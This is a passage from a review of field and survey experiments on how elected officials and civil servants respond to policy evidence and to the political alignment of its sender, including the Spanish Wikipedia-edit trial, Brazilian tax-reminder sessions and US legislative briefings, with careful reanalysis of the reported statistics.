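Bergan and colleagues' experiment with 232 elected local officials also found that views shifted across party lines. It covered two policies that conservatives tend to favour (stand-your-ground laws and focused deterrence, a crime-reduction strategy) and two that liberals tend to favour (rent control and cash assistance). Each official read strong or weak evidence on two of the four. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as one small study or a local news story, barely changed it. These officials therefore distinguished between good and bad evidence, unlike the city and county employees in Spohn and colleagues' study, who gave much the same answers whatever the evaluation method.

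However, the strong and weak versions differed in more than strength. For cash assistance, officials read about either scholarly reviews of American programmes or a news report on a single programme in Birmingham, Alabama, so they may have responded to the prestige of scholarship without thinking about sample sizes. The effect of politics on how officials rated the evidence itself varied by issue. Conservatives were harder to convince on cash assistance even when the evidence was strong, but on rent control, strong evidence removed the difference between conservatives and others.

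Rent control appears in both American experiments, which probably moved officials in opposite directions. Most economists oppose it, so Lee's expert summary presumably made officials less favourable to it, whereas the strong research in Bergan's experiment raised their support by more than a point. Both results are encouraging for someone who wants officials to listen, but an official who reads one well-supported brief may adopt whatever case its writer selected, even if that case is wrong.

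A third study, *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), compared legislators with a large sample of the public. It reports that legislators' beliefs about what bills would cost or save were inaccurate and biased. After they received expert fiscal research, their beliefs became more accurate and more closely related to their positions on the bills. They didn't reason better than the public or learn more from the research than the public did. But they did seem to rely on accurate beliefs by the time they voted, which the study attributes to the way legislatures work. If that is right, a brief that goes into the official analysis of a bill could matter more than one that reaches a legislator months earlier.

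### When an official's own programme disappoints

Evidence can also be unwelcome for professional reasons. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) tested a method that many American states use to persuade families to save for college. Working with the Illinois State Treasurer's Office, they emailed 150,000 residents about a college savings account and offered a random three-quarters of them $10, $50 or $100 for opening one. Over four weeks, nobody without an offer opened an account, compared with 1 person offered $10, 11 offered $50 and 9 offered $100.

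Briscese and List call this a null result. But if the groups were equal in size, a split of 11 sign-ups to none would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 trials, so the larger payments probably had an effect. Even so, they produced only two or three accounts per 10,000 emails, which no state would consider a success.

They then invited about 1,200 people attending a national conference for state treasurers' staff, many of whom run these savings accounts or similar schemes, to take a survey, and 143 responded. Everyone first predicted the results of an earlier pilot with 7,500 emails. A random half then learned that only four people had opened accounts. Those who saw this result overwhelmingly predicted that the full trial would fail too, while the others remained optimistic. Staff evidently accepted bad news about a method that many of their own offices use.

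It is less clear what the staff concluded from the pilot. Briscese and List write that the staff became less keen on experiments in general, which they call "experiment aversion". The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute likewise reports in its summary of the research that the staff began to doubt similar schemes elsewhere and even the scientific approach. But when the staff divided an imaginary $100,000 between projects, those who had seen the pilot gave less to expanding the scheme and more to new evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with a simple dislike of experiments. The survey was also small, and Briscese and List had not registered their analysis in advance.

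Losing some faith in the research would not have been unreasonable either. The staff saw a trial with four sign-ups, one of them from someone who had received no offer, which is almost no evidence on whether $100 works better than $10. They may have doubted that particular trial, or feared that a failed experiment would harm their office. That fear would have some basis, because when Briscese and List showed the results to 1,200 members of the public, support for experiments held up but trust in the government agencies fell.

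A follow-up should help to separate these reasons. In a plan published under the same title, Briscese and List (2026) propose showing savings officials disappointing results from a trial of letters about retirement saving. Some officials will also read why the trial is reliable. If these officials still turn against experiments, doubts about the trial's quality can't be the main reason. Officials will also divide lottery tickets between a free evaluation of one of their own programmes and a $1,000 donation to charity, so showing support for research will mean giving up some chance of the donation. Briscese and List don't predict whether bad news will increase or reduce officials' interest in experiments.

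### Why the experiments disagree

Danish councillors showed bias even about road maintenance, while American officials moved towards the evidence on stand-your-ground laws and needle exchanges, so the divisiveness of the subject does not fully explain why the findings conflict. The labels "public" and "private" clearly triggered the bias in Denmark, since councillors' politics did not affect how they read tables labelled A and B.

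The difference between facts and policies doesn't explain it either. If officials mainly resisted by accepting awkward facts but refusing to change their policies, resistance should have appeared where researchers measured support for a policy. Bergan and colleagues measured such support and found that it changed, while the Danish councillors made their mistakes on a question of fact. Some Danish politicians do respond in something like this way, though. Those on the left usually rank academic results below pupils' well-being, but reverse the order when they learn that public schools have the better academic results.

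Low response rates may explain some of the disagreement between studies. The studies that found the clearest bias had response rates of 39% or more. The 232 officials in Bergan's experiment came from a database of more than 15,000, so if the researchers invited everyone in it, only about 1.5% took part. Officials who volunteer for such a study are probably more willing than their colleagues to follow research.

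The two kinds of experiment also measured different things. The Danish team recorded how many councillors read a table correctly, while Lee measured how far opinions moved. Before seeing any figures, a committed supporter of public schools would presumably have guessed that the public school was better. If half of such people then said that the private school had done better, the figures had changed many answers, even though these people were still far less accurate than supporters of private schools. In Lee's kind of experiment, both parties can follow the evidence without getting any closer to each other. If Republicans rate a policy at 2 out of 7 and Democrats rate it at 5, and both move up by one point, they still disagree by three points.

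For a writer, the most useful difference between these studies is whether officials had to work out the conclusion themselves. Lee told officials in words what the experts thought, and Bergan and colleagues told them what the research had found. The Danish councillors and the aid staff got raw numbers and had to calculate the result. The Danish survey had no "don't know" option, so councillors who gave up on the calculation had to guess, and people probably guess in line with what they already believe. An official who reads a plain statement of the result can still reject it, especially if it comes from a think tank with opposing politics, but she is much less likely to mistake it for its opposite.

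Researchers could test this directly by giving officials the same unwelcome table and adding a one-sentence conclusion for a random half of them. None of these experiments did so. Until someone does, it seems sensible to state the finding in a sentence and use the table to support it.

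## Who sends the brief

Officials may trust a finding more when it comes from their own side of politics. In the 2012 trial, Lawrence Haddad's name had no detectable effect on what readers believed, but most of them did not know his work. Later researchers used senders that officials were much more likely to recognise, including two of Spain's most influential think tanks.

### Spanish towns and their Wikipedia pages

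*Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, July 2026) reports a field experiment in 5,678 Spanish municipalities, about 70% of the country's total. Adoption increased by 65% when the sender and the town's government were on the same side. This main result is the same in the published abstract and the team's 2024 working paper, which is the source of the detailed figures.

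The researchers recommended that each town improve its Wikipedia page to attract tourists. In an earlier trial covering 60 Spanish towns, other economists had added photographs and details of festivals and landmarks to Wikipedia pages, and overnight stays rose by 9%. The recommendation suited an experiment because it cost almost nothing and Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit. It was also not obviously political, and in a later survey at least 94% of local policymakers called it neutral.

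The team classified each town's government as left-wing or right-wing, mainly by the mayor's party, and randomly divided the towns into six groups of about 950. In one group, each town received a policy brief from the think tank on its own side. Right-wing towns received it from FAES, chaired by a former conservative prime minister, and left-wing towns from Fundación Alternativas, which has its roots in the Socialist Party. In another group, each town received the same brief from the think tank on the opposite side. A third group received it from Berkay Özcan, one of the study's authors and a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), which has no obvious place in Spanish politics.

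Two more groups received a link to a newspaper article about the research, in either the right-leaning *El Mundo* or the left-leaning *Eldiario.es*. Again, members of one group got the newspaper on their own political side, and members of the other got the opposing one. The wording of the brief was the same for everyone who received it, as was the wording of the article. The last group received nothing.

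Every email came from the same small tourism research centre with the same subject line, so officials learned which institution was behind the brief or article only after opening it. The email summarised the finding, listed the recommended changes, and linked to the brief or article and to instructions for editing Wikipedia. The team sent reminders from May to December 2022 and had callers phone the town halls to say an email was waiting. Two coders who did not know which group a town belonged to then looked for edits that matched the recommendations.

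| Source of the information | Towns with a recommended edit | Difference from control (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2.55% | | | |
| Aligned think tank | 4.2% | +1.68 | 0.1 to 3.3 | +66% |
| Aligned newspaper | 4.2% | +1.67 | −0.1 to 3.5 | +65% |
| LSE professor | 3.5% | +0.94 | −0.7 to 2.6 | +37% |
| Opposing newspaper | 3.0% | +0.41 | −1.1 to 1.9 | +16% |
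| Opposing think tank | 2.7% | +0.19 | −1.3 to 1.7 | +7% |

Together, the aligned senders raised adoption by 1.67 percentage points (p = 0.03), which is the 65% increase reported in the abstract. That is about 32 additional towns out of some 1,900, so a campaigner would have to contact about 60 towns through an aligned sender for one more to edit its page. Other Wikipedia users undid about 30% of the recommended changes before the end of the year.

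The professor's brief had a little over half the effect of the aligned think tank's, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), as could the difference between the professor's brief and no information (p = 0.27). Briefs and newspaper articles did equally well, but this doesn't tell us much about press coverage, since officials received the article by email with a summary attached.

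### How much to trust the result

*Informer ideology matters*, a plain-language summary of the trial, states that information from an opposing institution has no effect, but the trial can't establish that. The estimated combined effect of opposing senders was 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from about −1.0 to 1.6, so the true effect could be nearly as large as the estimate for aligned senders.

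The comparison between aligned and opposing senders is better evidence, because both sets of towns received the same emails and phone calls, while the control towns received neither. The gap was about 1.4 points (p = 0.02). The team also registered its main outcome in advance. The groups had edited their pages at similar rates in the same months of 2019, before anyone sent an email.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Before the trial, García-Hombrados and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect an effect of about 2.3 points from aligned senders. In a trial of that size, an effect of 1.7 points needs some luck to reach statistical significance, and estimates that reach it with the help of luck tend to be too high. The researchers point to errors that would make the estimate too low, such as misclassifying a town's politics or officials in control towns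 hearing about the research. But only five of 236 survey respondents from control towns remembered receiving any such information.

The team estimates that using an opposing sender instead of an aligned one costs €2,192 per town per year in lost tourist revenue. If this is a simple average over all the towns, each additional town that edits its page gains roughly €160,000 a year, which looks optimistic given that towns in the sample average about 8,000 people.

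Other researchers expected much larger effects. For *Evidence based policy adoption and ideological alignment*, Rey-Biel, García-Hombrados and colleagues (2024) collected predictions from 84 academics before the results were public. On average, the academics expected 33.9% of towns to adopt the recommendation with an aligned sender, 28.3% with the professor, 20.6% with an opposing sender and 13.9% with no information. They got the order right, but their predicted 20-point gap between aligned senders and the control group was twelve times the real one.

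The forecasters were wrong partly because they overestimated how often towns edit their Wikipedia pages at all, since even their prediction for the control group was more than five times too high. They also overestimated how many people would read beyond the email. They expected 49% of recipients to open it, not far above the actual 38%, but they expected between 30% and 46% to click on a link, depending on the sender, and only about 6% did.

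### Access, belief and adoption

The sender's politics could affect whether officials read the evidence, believe it or act on it. García-Hombrados and colleagues tried to find out which.

Officials showed no sign of avoiding material from the other side. In about 12% of the towns that received emails, somebody clicked on at least one link. For both briefs and articles, the share of towns that clicked differed by less than one percentage point between aligned and opposing senders. The professor's brief got the most clicks, but chance could explain the difference.

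But this covers only part of access. The researchers hid the institution's name until officials opened the email. This kept the groups comparable, but it also meant that officials couldn't ignore an email because it came from a think tank they disliked. An ordinary mailing from FAES would show that name in the inbox, and many left-wing mayors might delete it unread. The email also contained the main finding and the recommendations, so an official could act on them without clicking anything.

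To study belief, the team ran a survey experiment in April and May 2023. They invited about 17,000 local policymakers, and 1,600 responded. In the towns from the main trial, about half of the respondents were councillors, 26% to 31% were mayors, and most of the rest were administrative staff. These towns had an average of 22,000 inhabitants, compared with 5,000 in the towns where nobody responded.

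The survey asked about road signs that display the number of people killed in traffic accidents. Most respondents expected the signs to reduce accidents or make no difference. Respondents then read the same summary of a study in *Science*, which had found that the signs increased accidents nearby. The researchers randomly attributed the summary to the aligned think tank, the opposing think tank or LSE. The table shows the estimated answers of the 951 people in the analysis.

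| | Opposing think tank | Aligned think tank | LSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the study | 49.7% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Would follow its recommendation | 34.1% | 43.4% | 48.3% |
| Both | 20.1% | 28.1% | 34.5% |

The aligned think tank and LSE were clearly more persuasive than the opposing think tank, and LSE did at least as well as the aligned think tank on every measure. These effects are far larger than the effects on adoption. The questionnaire may explain part of them, since respondents who had just read a think tank's name could show distrust of it with a single click.

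The survey had no group that read nothing and no group that read the summary without a named sender. It therefore can't show whether the opposing think tank changed anyone's mind, or whether naming it made the study less believable than leaving the sender out. Still, half of the respondents believed a surprising result from an opposing think tank.

Respondents from towns in the main trial also heard from the same kind of sender as before. Someone whose information about the road signs came from LSE may have received emails about Wikipedia in LSE's name for much of the previous year. This familiarity could have affected the answers, though it is hard to say in which direction.

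Comparing the two experiments, García-Hombrados and colleagues found that LSE changed beliefs as much as the aligned think tank did but increased adoption only about half as much. They suggest that the sender's politics also matter after an official is convinced. They write that officials were nearly twice as likely to adopt the policy when the aligned think tank sent the brief, but that ratio applies only to the increases over the control group. The adoption rates themselves were 4.2% for the think tank and 3.5% for LSE, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The experiments also concerned different policies, one that towns could start and another that respondents would have to reject.

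The survey contains better evidence that believing a study is not enough to make people follow its recommendation. For every sender, more than half of the respondents who believed the study said they would not follow its recommendation. Some who did not believe the study said they would follow the recommendation anyway.

If the sender's politics do matter after officials have formed their beliefs, the reason is unclear. The policy costs almost nothing, so money can't be the obstacle. The researchers also doubt that party discipline is the reason, because an aligned think tank had no more influence on towns run by the party historically linked to it than on other towns on the same political side. But only about 40 towns in the group sent the aligned think tank's brief made a recommended edit, so a comparison by party could detect only a very large difference.

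### A climate scientist or a fellow politician

A sender's profession may matter as well as their politics. In *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, Pereira, Giger and colleagues tested whether local politicians respond better to an outside expert or to a fellow politician. In spring 2021, Oxford Net Zero, a climate research programme at the University of Oxford, invited local politicians in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland to a webinar on reaching net zero emissions.

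The invitation came either from a climate scientist who had helped write a major United Nations climate report or from a city councillor. Both were based in Britain, shared the same gender and ethnicity, and were similar in age. The team used the same email address and subject line for both, and named the sender in the opening sentences. Recipients opened 5,298 of the 21,932 invitations, and the team compared responses among those who opened them.

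Politicians in Europe were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link when the scientist invited them than when a fellow politician did (p = 0.03), and the estimated difference was in the same direction in all five European countries. The researchers had predicted the opposite, since legislators often take cues from colleagues. In Germany, some recipients got an invitation from a German councillor instead of the British one, which made almost no difference.

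In the United States, the click rate was 4.2 points lower for the scientist's invitation, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Republicans were 14.7 points less likely to click when the scientist invited them (p = 0.04), and Democrats 7 points less likely (p = 0.39). Pereira and colleagues suggest that the politicisation of climate science explains the American result. This may be right, but the estimates for the two parties are so imprecise that the gap between them could also be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that some Americans may have objected to a European expert.

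A click is also a weak sign of interest. The team counted clicks on any link in the email, including one to the sender's website, so some Europeans may have clicked to look up the scientist rather than the webinar. Nineteen days after the invitation, Oxford Net Zero sent a follow-up email asking the politicians to join a campaign of cities pledging to reach net zero. Who had sent the invitation made no detectable difference to how many politicians clicked on the campaign link. The researchers had also planned to count webinar registrations and pledges, but could not match them to the invitations.

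*Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence*, by Guedes-Neto, suggests that the preferred outsider also varies by country. Researchers invited nearly 9,000 national civil servants in Peru, India and Tanzania to a training session on a website that summarises randomized trials. The invitation came from either American or local researchers. Civil servants in Peru responded more to the Americans, but those in India and Tanzania did not.

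### Civil servants and think tanks

The staff who screen officials' reading may also judge a brief by its sender. The political scientist Carey Doberstein tested this on policy analysts in the government of British Columbia, and describes the results in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* The analysts read excerpts of real research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy for couples. The excerpts came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Half the analysts saw the true authors, and the other half saw the same excerpts with the authors switched.

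An excerpt on the minimum wage from the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, had the lowest average credibility of any on that subject when it carried the institute's name. When Doberstein attributed it to University of Toronto academics, the odds that an analyst would choose a higher credibility rating roughly quadrupled. If half of the analysts had rated it at least "somewhat credible" before, about 80% would do so afterward. Attributing a paper by Toronto economists to a left-wing think tank lowered the odds of a higher rating by 68%, which would reduce a share of 50% to about 24%.

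Overall, analysts trusted universities most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups. Doberstein reports that the results were similar in three other provinces. He thinks the analysts are broadly right to be wary of think tanks, but that they may rely too much on the source's name and scrutinize academics too little.

These analysts gave lower credibility ratings to think tanks on both left and right, whereas the Spanish towns responded at least as well to a friendly think tank as to a professor. The analysts are supposed to serve whichever party is in power, so it is awkward for them to pass a known campaigner's report to their superiors. A mayor has a party and may see the same think tank as an ally. But the two experiments also measured different things, and a Spanish civil servant asked to rate credibility might have preferred the professor too. If a think tank's brief has to get past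 staff before it reaches a politician, a university co-author may help.

### Does the messenger matter more than the content?

The researchers in the Spanish trial never varied the evidence, so they could not tell whether the sender matters more. A hypothetical trial that varied both would send officials either a strong or a weak brief, from either an aligned or an opposing think tank, and record how many adopt the policy.

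| | Aligned sender | Opposing sender |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 8% | 6% |
| Weak evidence | 3% | 1% |

The sender makes a difference of two percentage points here, and the strength of the evidence makes a difference of five. If the researchers had sent only the strong brief, they would have had only the top row. They would have correctly found that the sender matters, but they could not have told whether the strength of the evidence matters, because the top row would be the same if weak evidence had also produced 8% and 6%.

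A trial with fixed text can therefore measure the sender's effect for that text. The Spanish trial does this well because the aligned and opposing versions differed only in the sender. It can't show whether officials acted on the evidence at all. Some mayors may have edited the page only because a friendly think tank suggested it. Testing this would have required another group that received the recommendation from an aligned think tank without the evidence.

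Other researchers have changed the content and kept the sender the same. Bergan and colleagues found that strong evidence moved officials more than weak evidence did, and Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian officials gave larger studies more weight. A trial of emails to American legislators about AI compared stories with expert information. These experiments show that content can matter, but not how much it matters compared with the sender.

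Three of the experiments described here varied both.

| | Who took part | Sender | Content | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Local politicians in six countries | Scientist or councillor | Short-term or long-term benefits; local opinion data or none | Clicks |
| Public Health Post (Doberstein) | Canadian policy analysts | University, think tank or advocacy group | Different research excerpts | Credibility ratings |
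| Guedes-Neto | Civil servants in three countries | American or local researchers | Whether colleagues had already shown interest | Interest in training |

In the European half of the climate experiment, using the scientist's name as the sender led politicians to click slightly more links, while stressing long-term instead of short-term benefits had almost no effect. In the United States, the content may have mattered more. Some politicians saw figures on how many of their constituents supported climate action. These figures did not increase clicks on average, but they made politicians respond more to local opinion. Each additional five points of local support for regulating carbon emissions increased the figures' effect on the chance of a click by ten points. However, the researchers could not randomly assign local support, so places with high support may have differed in other ways.

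The civil servants in Peru, India and Tanzania were less interested when they read in the invitation that others in their ministry had already accepted. Guedes-Neto suggests that civil servants see knowledge as something colleagues can share, or as an advantage that is worth less once others have it. Adding "your colleagues are already using this" to a brief could therefore put readers off.

The Canadian experiment comes closest to supporting the idea that the messenger matters more than the message, since changing the name on an excerpt moved it from the bottom of the ratings to a much better position. But the analysts were rating credibility, which depends partly on the author, and an excerpt gives a reader little chance to check the work. All the excerpts came from published policy research, and none came from a plainly bad study, so Doberstein could not show that analysts would accept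 such a study because it came from Toronto.

The comparison between sender and content also depends on how much researchers vary each. FAES and Fundación Alternativas are about as far apart as two mainstream Spanish think tanks can be, while short-term and long-term arguments for the same webinar are quite similar. An experiment that compared two moderate think tanks and replaced a large randomized trial with an anecdote might make content look far more important. None of these experiments varied both the sender and the strength of the evidence and then measured adoption, so they don't support a general claim about which matters more.

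A follow-up in Spain should test the role of politics again, though it will not settle this. Capozza (2026), in *Policy Diffusion, Popularity Cues, and Ideological Alignment*, registered a trial in 5,666 municipalities to run from June to October 2026. Each town in the treatment groups is offered a free update to its Wikipedia page by email. Some emails describe earlier adopters from the town's own side of politics and others describe adopters from the opposite side. The researchers also vary whether adoption sounds common or rare. They estimate a 77% chance of detecting an effect on adoption as large as the original 1.68 points, and they could easily miss a smaller one.

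### Choosing a sender for a mixed audience

Estimates from García-Hombrados and colleagues suggest that a partisan sender has no advantage with a mixed audience, although the researchers describe a trade-off between persuading one side strongly and reaching both. Suppose FAES sends its brief to equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing towns. Adoption would rise by 1.68 points in the right-wing towns and 0.19 points in the left-wing towns, an average of about 0.94. The professor's brief also raised adoption by 0.94 points.

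The benefit came from matching each town with the think tank on its side politically. The researchers could do this because two rival think tanks had agreed to send the same text. A campaigner would find that hard to arrange on a subject that divides the parties. A brief signed by both think tanks might be more practical, but the researchers did not test one.

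## From changed belief to changed policy

Editing a Wikipedia page is easier than adopting most policies, yet fewer than one in 20 Spanish towns made the edit, even when a friendly think tank sent the brief. Trials that gave officials more than an email have found larger effects, at least among the officials who attended. The largest of these trials to measure whether towns were using a policy took place in Brazil, where researchers checked up to two years later.

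### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Hjort and colleagues, who tested how Brazilian officials weigh research, ran a separate experiment on whether mayors act on it. In October and November 2016, the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association that trains and supports local governments, hosted a convention in Brasília for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The experiment included 1,818 attending mayors from towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people. The researchers randomly chose 881 of them and invited them, by email and text message, to an optional session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 were not invited to the session but could attend the rest of the convention.

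The session lasted 45 minutes. A Brazilian instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, showed the mayors a template for a letter reminding residents to pay their taxes, and went through the results of trials of such letters. In one trial, in Peru, a simple reminder had raised tax compliance by 10%. She also told them that the letter should give the deadline, mention the possibility of fines or audits, and say that most people pay on time. After questions, each mayor received a printed policy brief with the same content.

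Of the mayors invited, 37.9% attended the session. That is a good turnout, given that they could have met other politicians instead and some invitations went to outdated addresses. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which towns had been invited phoned the mayors and the heads of their tax offices, and reached at least one of them in 81% of the towns. In the control group, 32% of respondents said their town sent some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

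That figure applies to mayors who attended because they were invited. Younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend, so Hjort and colleagues compared all invited mayors with all uninvited ones, then divided the difference by the extra attendance the invitation produced. Multiplying the figure by that extra attendance gives the effect per mayor invited. Slightly under 1% of uninvited mayors attended anyway, so the invitation raised attendance by about 37 percentage points, and 37% of 10.3 is 3.8 percentage points.

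This agrees with *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024), a later comparison of adoption studies that lists average adoption in the Brazilian experiment as 36%. If that figure is for the invited towns, it is close to the 35.5% obtained by adding 3.8 points to the control group's 31.7%.

An organiser would therefore have to invite about 26 mayors, or get about ten to attend, for one more town to send reminders. Even these numbers are uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of attending runs from roughly zero to 21 percentage points, and for the effect of an invitation from roughly zero to eight. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 2,400 towns in each group to reliably detect an effect of 3.8 points, more than twice as many as this one had. As in Spain, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

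The researchers found similar effects when they analysed the answers of mayors (11.3 points) and tax officials (10.3 points) separately. This is reassuring because a mayor who remembered the session might have wanted to please its organisers, but the head of the tax office had little reason to.

### The session, the brief or the reminder

Every mayor who attended got both the talk and the brief, so the trial can't separate the brief's effect from the talk's. The researchers later emailed invited mayors who had missed the session a link to the brief, but few clicked on it, and those who did were presumably the most interested.

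Separating the effect of the brief from that of the session would take a third group of mayors who received the brief without the session. If the brief alone had half the effect of an invitation, a trial would need about 9,500 towns in each group to detect it reliably, but Brazil has only 5,570 towns in total.

There is some indirect evidence that the information spread after the session. The researchers asked mayors and tax officials how much reminder letters would raise tax compliance in their town, and compared the answers with the 12% given in the session. In the control group, tax officials were off by about seven percentage points on average. Officials whose mayor had attended were off by about 1.5 points less, although the invitation had gone to the mayor. Hjort and colleagues suggest that having a brief to pass around may have helped, but the mayor could also simply have told the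 officials.

Hjort and colleagues argue that the research itself mattered, and that the session did more than remind mayors that collecting taxes is important. Such a reminder should also have led mayors to turn to other methods, such as discounts or lotteries for people who pay on time, but the use of these did not rise. They also argue that the session did not work simply by telling mayors that reminder letters exist, since about a third of towns already sent them. Beliefs about the letters were still more accurate more than a year later, as we would expect if the evidence had persuaded people.

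These arguments are reasonable, but none is decisive. A mayor in one of the other two-thirds of towns may never have thought of sending reminders. A mayor whose only lesson was "collect more tax" would probably start with the method she had just been given a template for. And a town that began sending letters for any reason would have learned something about how well they work. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well.

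Their other experiment, in which officials predicted the effects of a programme for young children, links belief to action more clearly. The researchers showed each official a randomly chosen study, and some studies reported larger effects than others. Officials then received new lottery tickets, which they could spend on practical advice about setting up such a programme. Those whose estimates rose because of the study they saw offered more tickets for the advice. This doesn't show that they would go on to run a programme, but the researchers caused the change in belief, and it came before the offers.

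### A one-page report and a conversation

American legislators have also acted on a short document when somebody came to their office to discuss it. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, ran a trial in an unnamed state legislature. Over three weeks, a staffer from the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus met individually with 76 of the 99 representatives and took them through one-page reports on bills about veterans. Each report set out the current law, the problem, the proposed change, its cost and the sponsors. The staffer made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

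Zelizer randomly selected four of the 16 bills for each representative's briefing. He could then compare how often representatives put their names to bills the staffer had explained to them and to bills the staffer had not. All 76 representatives agreed to a meeting; 74 met in person, one took the meeting by phone, and one sent an assistant.

Representatives cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). Later writers tend to quote this as a relative increase of more than 60%. The 304 briefings on individual bills produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every 19 briefings.

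Zelizer considers whether the staffer had just drawn attention to bills that representatives would otherwise have missed. If so, the briefings should have made a difference only to bills that never reached the floor, since he argues that everyone hears about the ones that do. The effect was almost the same for both kinds (5.8 and 5.2 points). Only six of the 16 bills reached the floor, though, so this comparison could easily miss a real difference.

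The briefings seem to have worked mainly on representatives who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured that inclination by how often a representative had signed the same sponsor's other bills. A briefing made little difference among those who had seldom signed them, but it raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7% among those who had signed them at an average rate. The pattern is clear only when he uses signatures from the same session. With signatures from the previous session, which the briefings could not have affected, it is weaker and could be due to chance.

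One bill had a serious drafting error, so the staffer's account of it was unfavourable. About 93% of representatives who had not been briefed on this bill voted for it, but support was 17 points lower among those who had. Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators responded to a flaw, though this is only one bill, which he picked out afterwards. The sponsor had also corrected the error by the time of the vote, so some representatives were apparently still holding back because of a problem that no longer existed. A brief that is accurate when an official reads it can therefore mislead her a few weeks later.

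A brief was unusually likely to make a difference in this legislature. Its members were part-time and had little staff support. It had abolished its veterans committee, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups. Cosponsoring a bill that helps veterans also has few downsides for a legislator, who can do it without asking anyone. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would sway a US senator on a famous bill.

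### Months of contact with Congress

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme run from Pennsylvania State University, gives legislators much more than one conversation. A trained associate first asks a legislator's staff what they are working on and what they need to know. The programme then finds researchers in that field, coaches them on how Congress works and what counts as lobbying, and arranges meetings. At the office's request, the researchers may also write a brief, testify at a hearing or comment on a bill's text.

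Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested the programme in 2019 on 96 congressional offices interested in child and family policy. The control group received only publicly available research material. Half of the trial's outcomes came from a survey of staff, mostly legislative assistants, about six months after the start. Staff in the programme rated research as 7% more valuable for understanding issues than control-group staff did. They did not rate it as more valuable for deciding what a policy should contain or for defending a position already taken.

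The other outcomes came from the bills. In the six months after the programme began, offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which referred to research. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices in the programme introduced a bill that referred to research. The two groups had not differed in the six months before.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether that figure is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. Overall, 65% of offices introduced at least one such bill. If the groups were the same size, with about 46 offices in each, a gap of 23 percentage points would mean that about 77% of offices in the programme and 54% of the others introduced one. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. A relative increase of 23% would mean about 72% and 58%, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

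The coders also counted a bill as using research if it called for new studies, for example by ordering an agency to investigate child abuse. Such a bill does not show that its author learned anything from existing research. Offices in the programme were no more likely to introduce a child or family bill, which the researchers had not set out to change. The researchers did not measure whether any bill passed or whether the bills described the research correctly. The trial shows that sustained contact can change what legislators' offices write, but it does not show whether this leads to different policies for children.

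### Seventy-five emails

Meeting with every office is expensive, so some of the same researchers tried email instead during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 American state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails over about a year, and another 1,016 to receive none.

Each email went out under the name of the researcher who wrote the attached fact sheet, which was usually one or two pages long. The email briefly explained why the subject mattered then and offered to answer questions. The team chose subjects that legislative staff had been asking about, such as overdoses, domestic violence and mask wearing. It also ran small experiments to learn which emails people opened. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges between the researcher and a legislator's office,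 including requests for a meeting or for testimony.

The outcome was what legislators wrote on social media. Those who received the emails, up to 75 each, published 24% more posts about Covid-19 containing research language (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). The simple averages over 16 months were 1.59 posts per legislator in the email group and 1.36 in the control group, a difference of about a quarter of a post.

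Most of the difference came from what the researchers call conceptual language, such as "disparities", "risk factors" and "social determinants". The fact sheets used the same vocabulary, so a legislator who reads "risk factors" every week may start writing it without changing her mind. Posts with terms about data and analysis also increased, by 67%, but posts about producing new research became less common. (The abstract reports a 31% fall, but the ratio in the results is 0.31, which is a 69% fall.) A computer counted the phrases, and nobody checked whether the posts were accurate.

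This result is still more hopeful for a think tank than the response to single emails, which few state legislators opened. Repetition, good timing and an author who answers questions may all have helped, but the trial can't separate their effects. Posting is also even easier than cosponsoring a bill, and a politician whose posts use better vocabulary could still vote either way.

### Teaching officials what a trial is

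*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment in Pakistan in which researchers spent months preparing officials before giving them a brief to read. The researchers worked with the academy that trains the country's elite civil servants, which admits roughly 200 of 15,000 candidates each year. The paper calls the participants deputy ministers, but they were appointed officials at the start of their careers. A lottery gave each of them either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to how economists tell causes from correlations, or *Mindsight*, a self-help book that served as a placebo (also described in the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*).

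Participants then watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays on the book, and discussed it in a workshop. The course counted for 5% of their academy marks, which affect their later postings, so they had good reason to pay attention.

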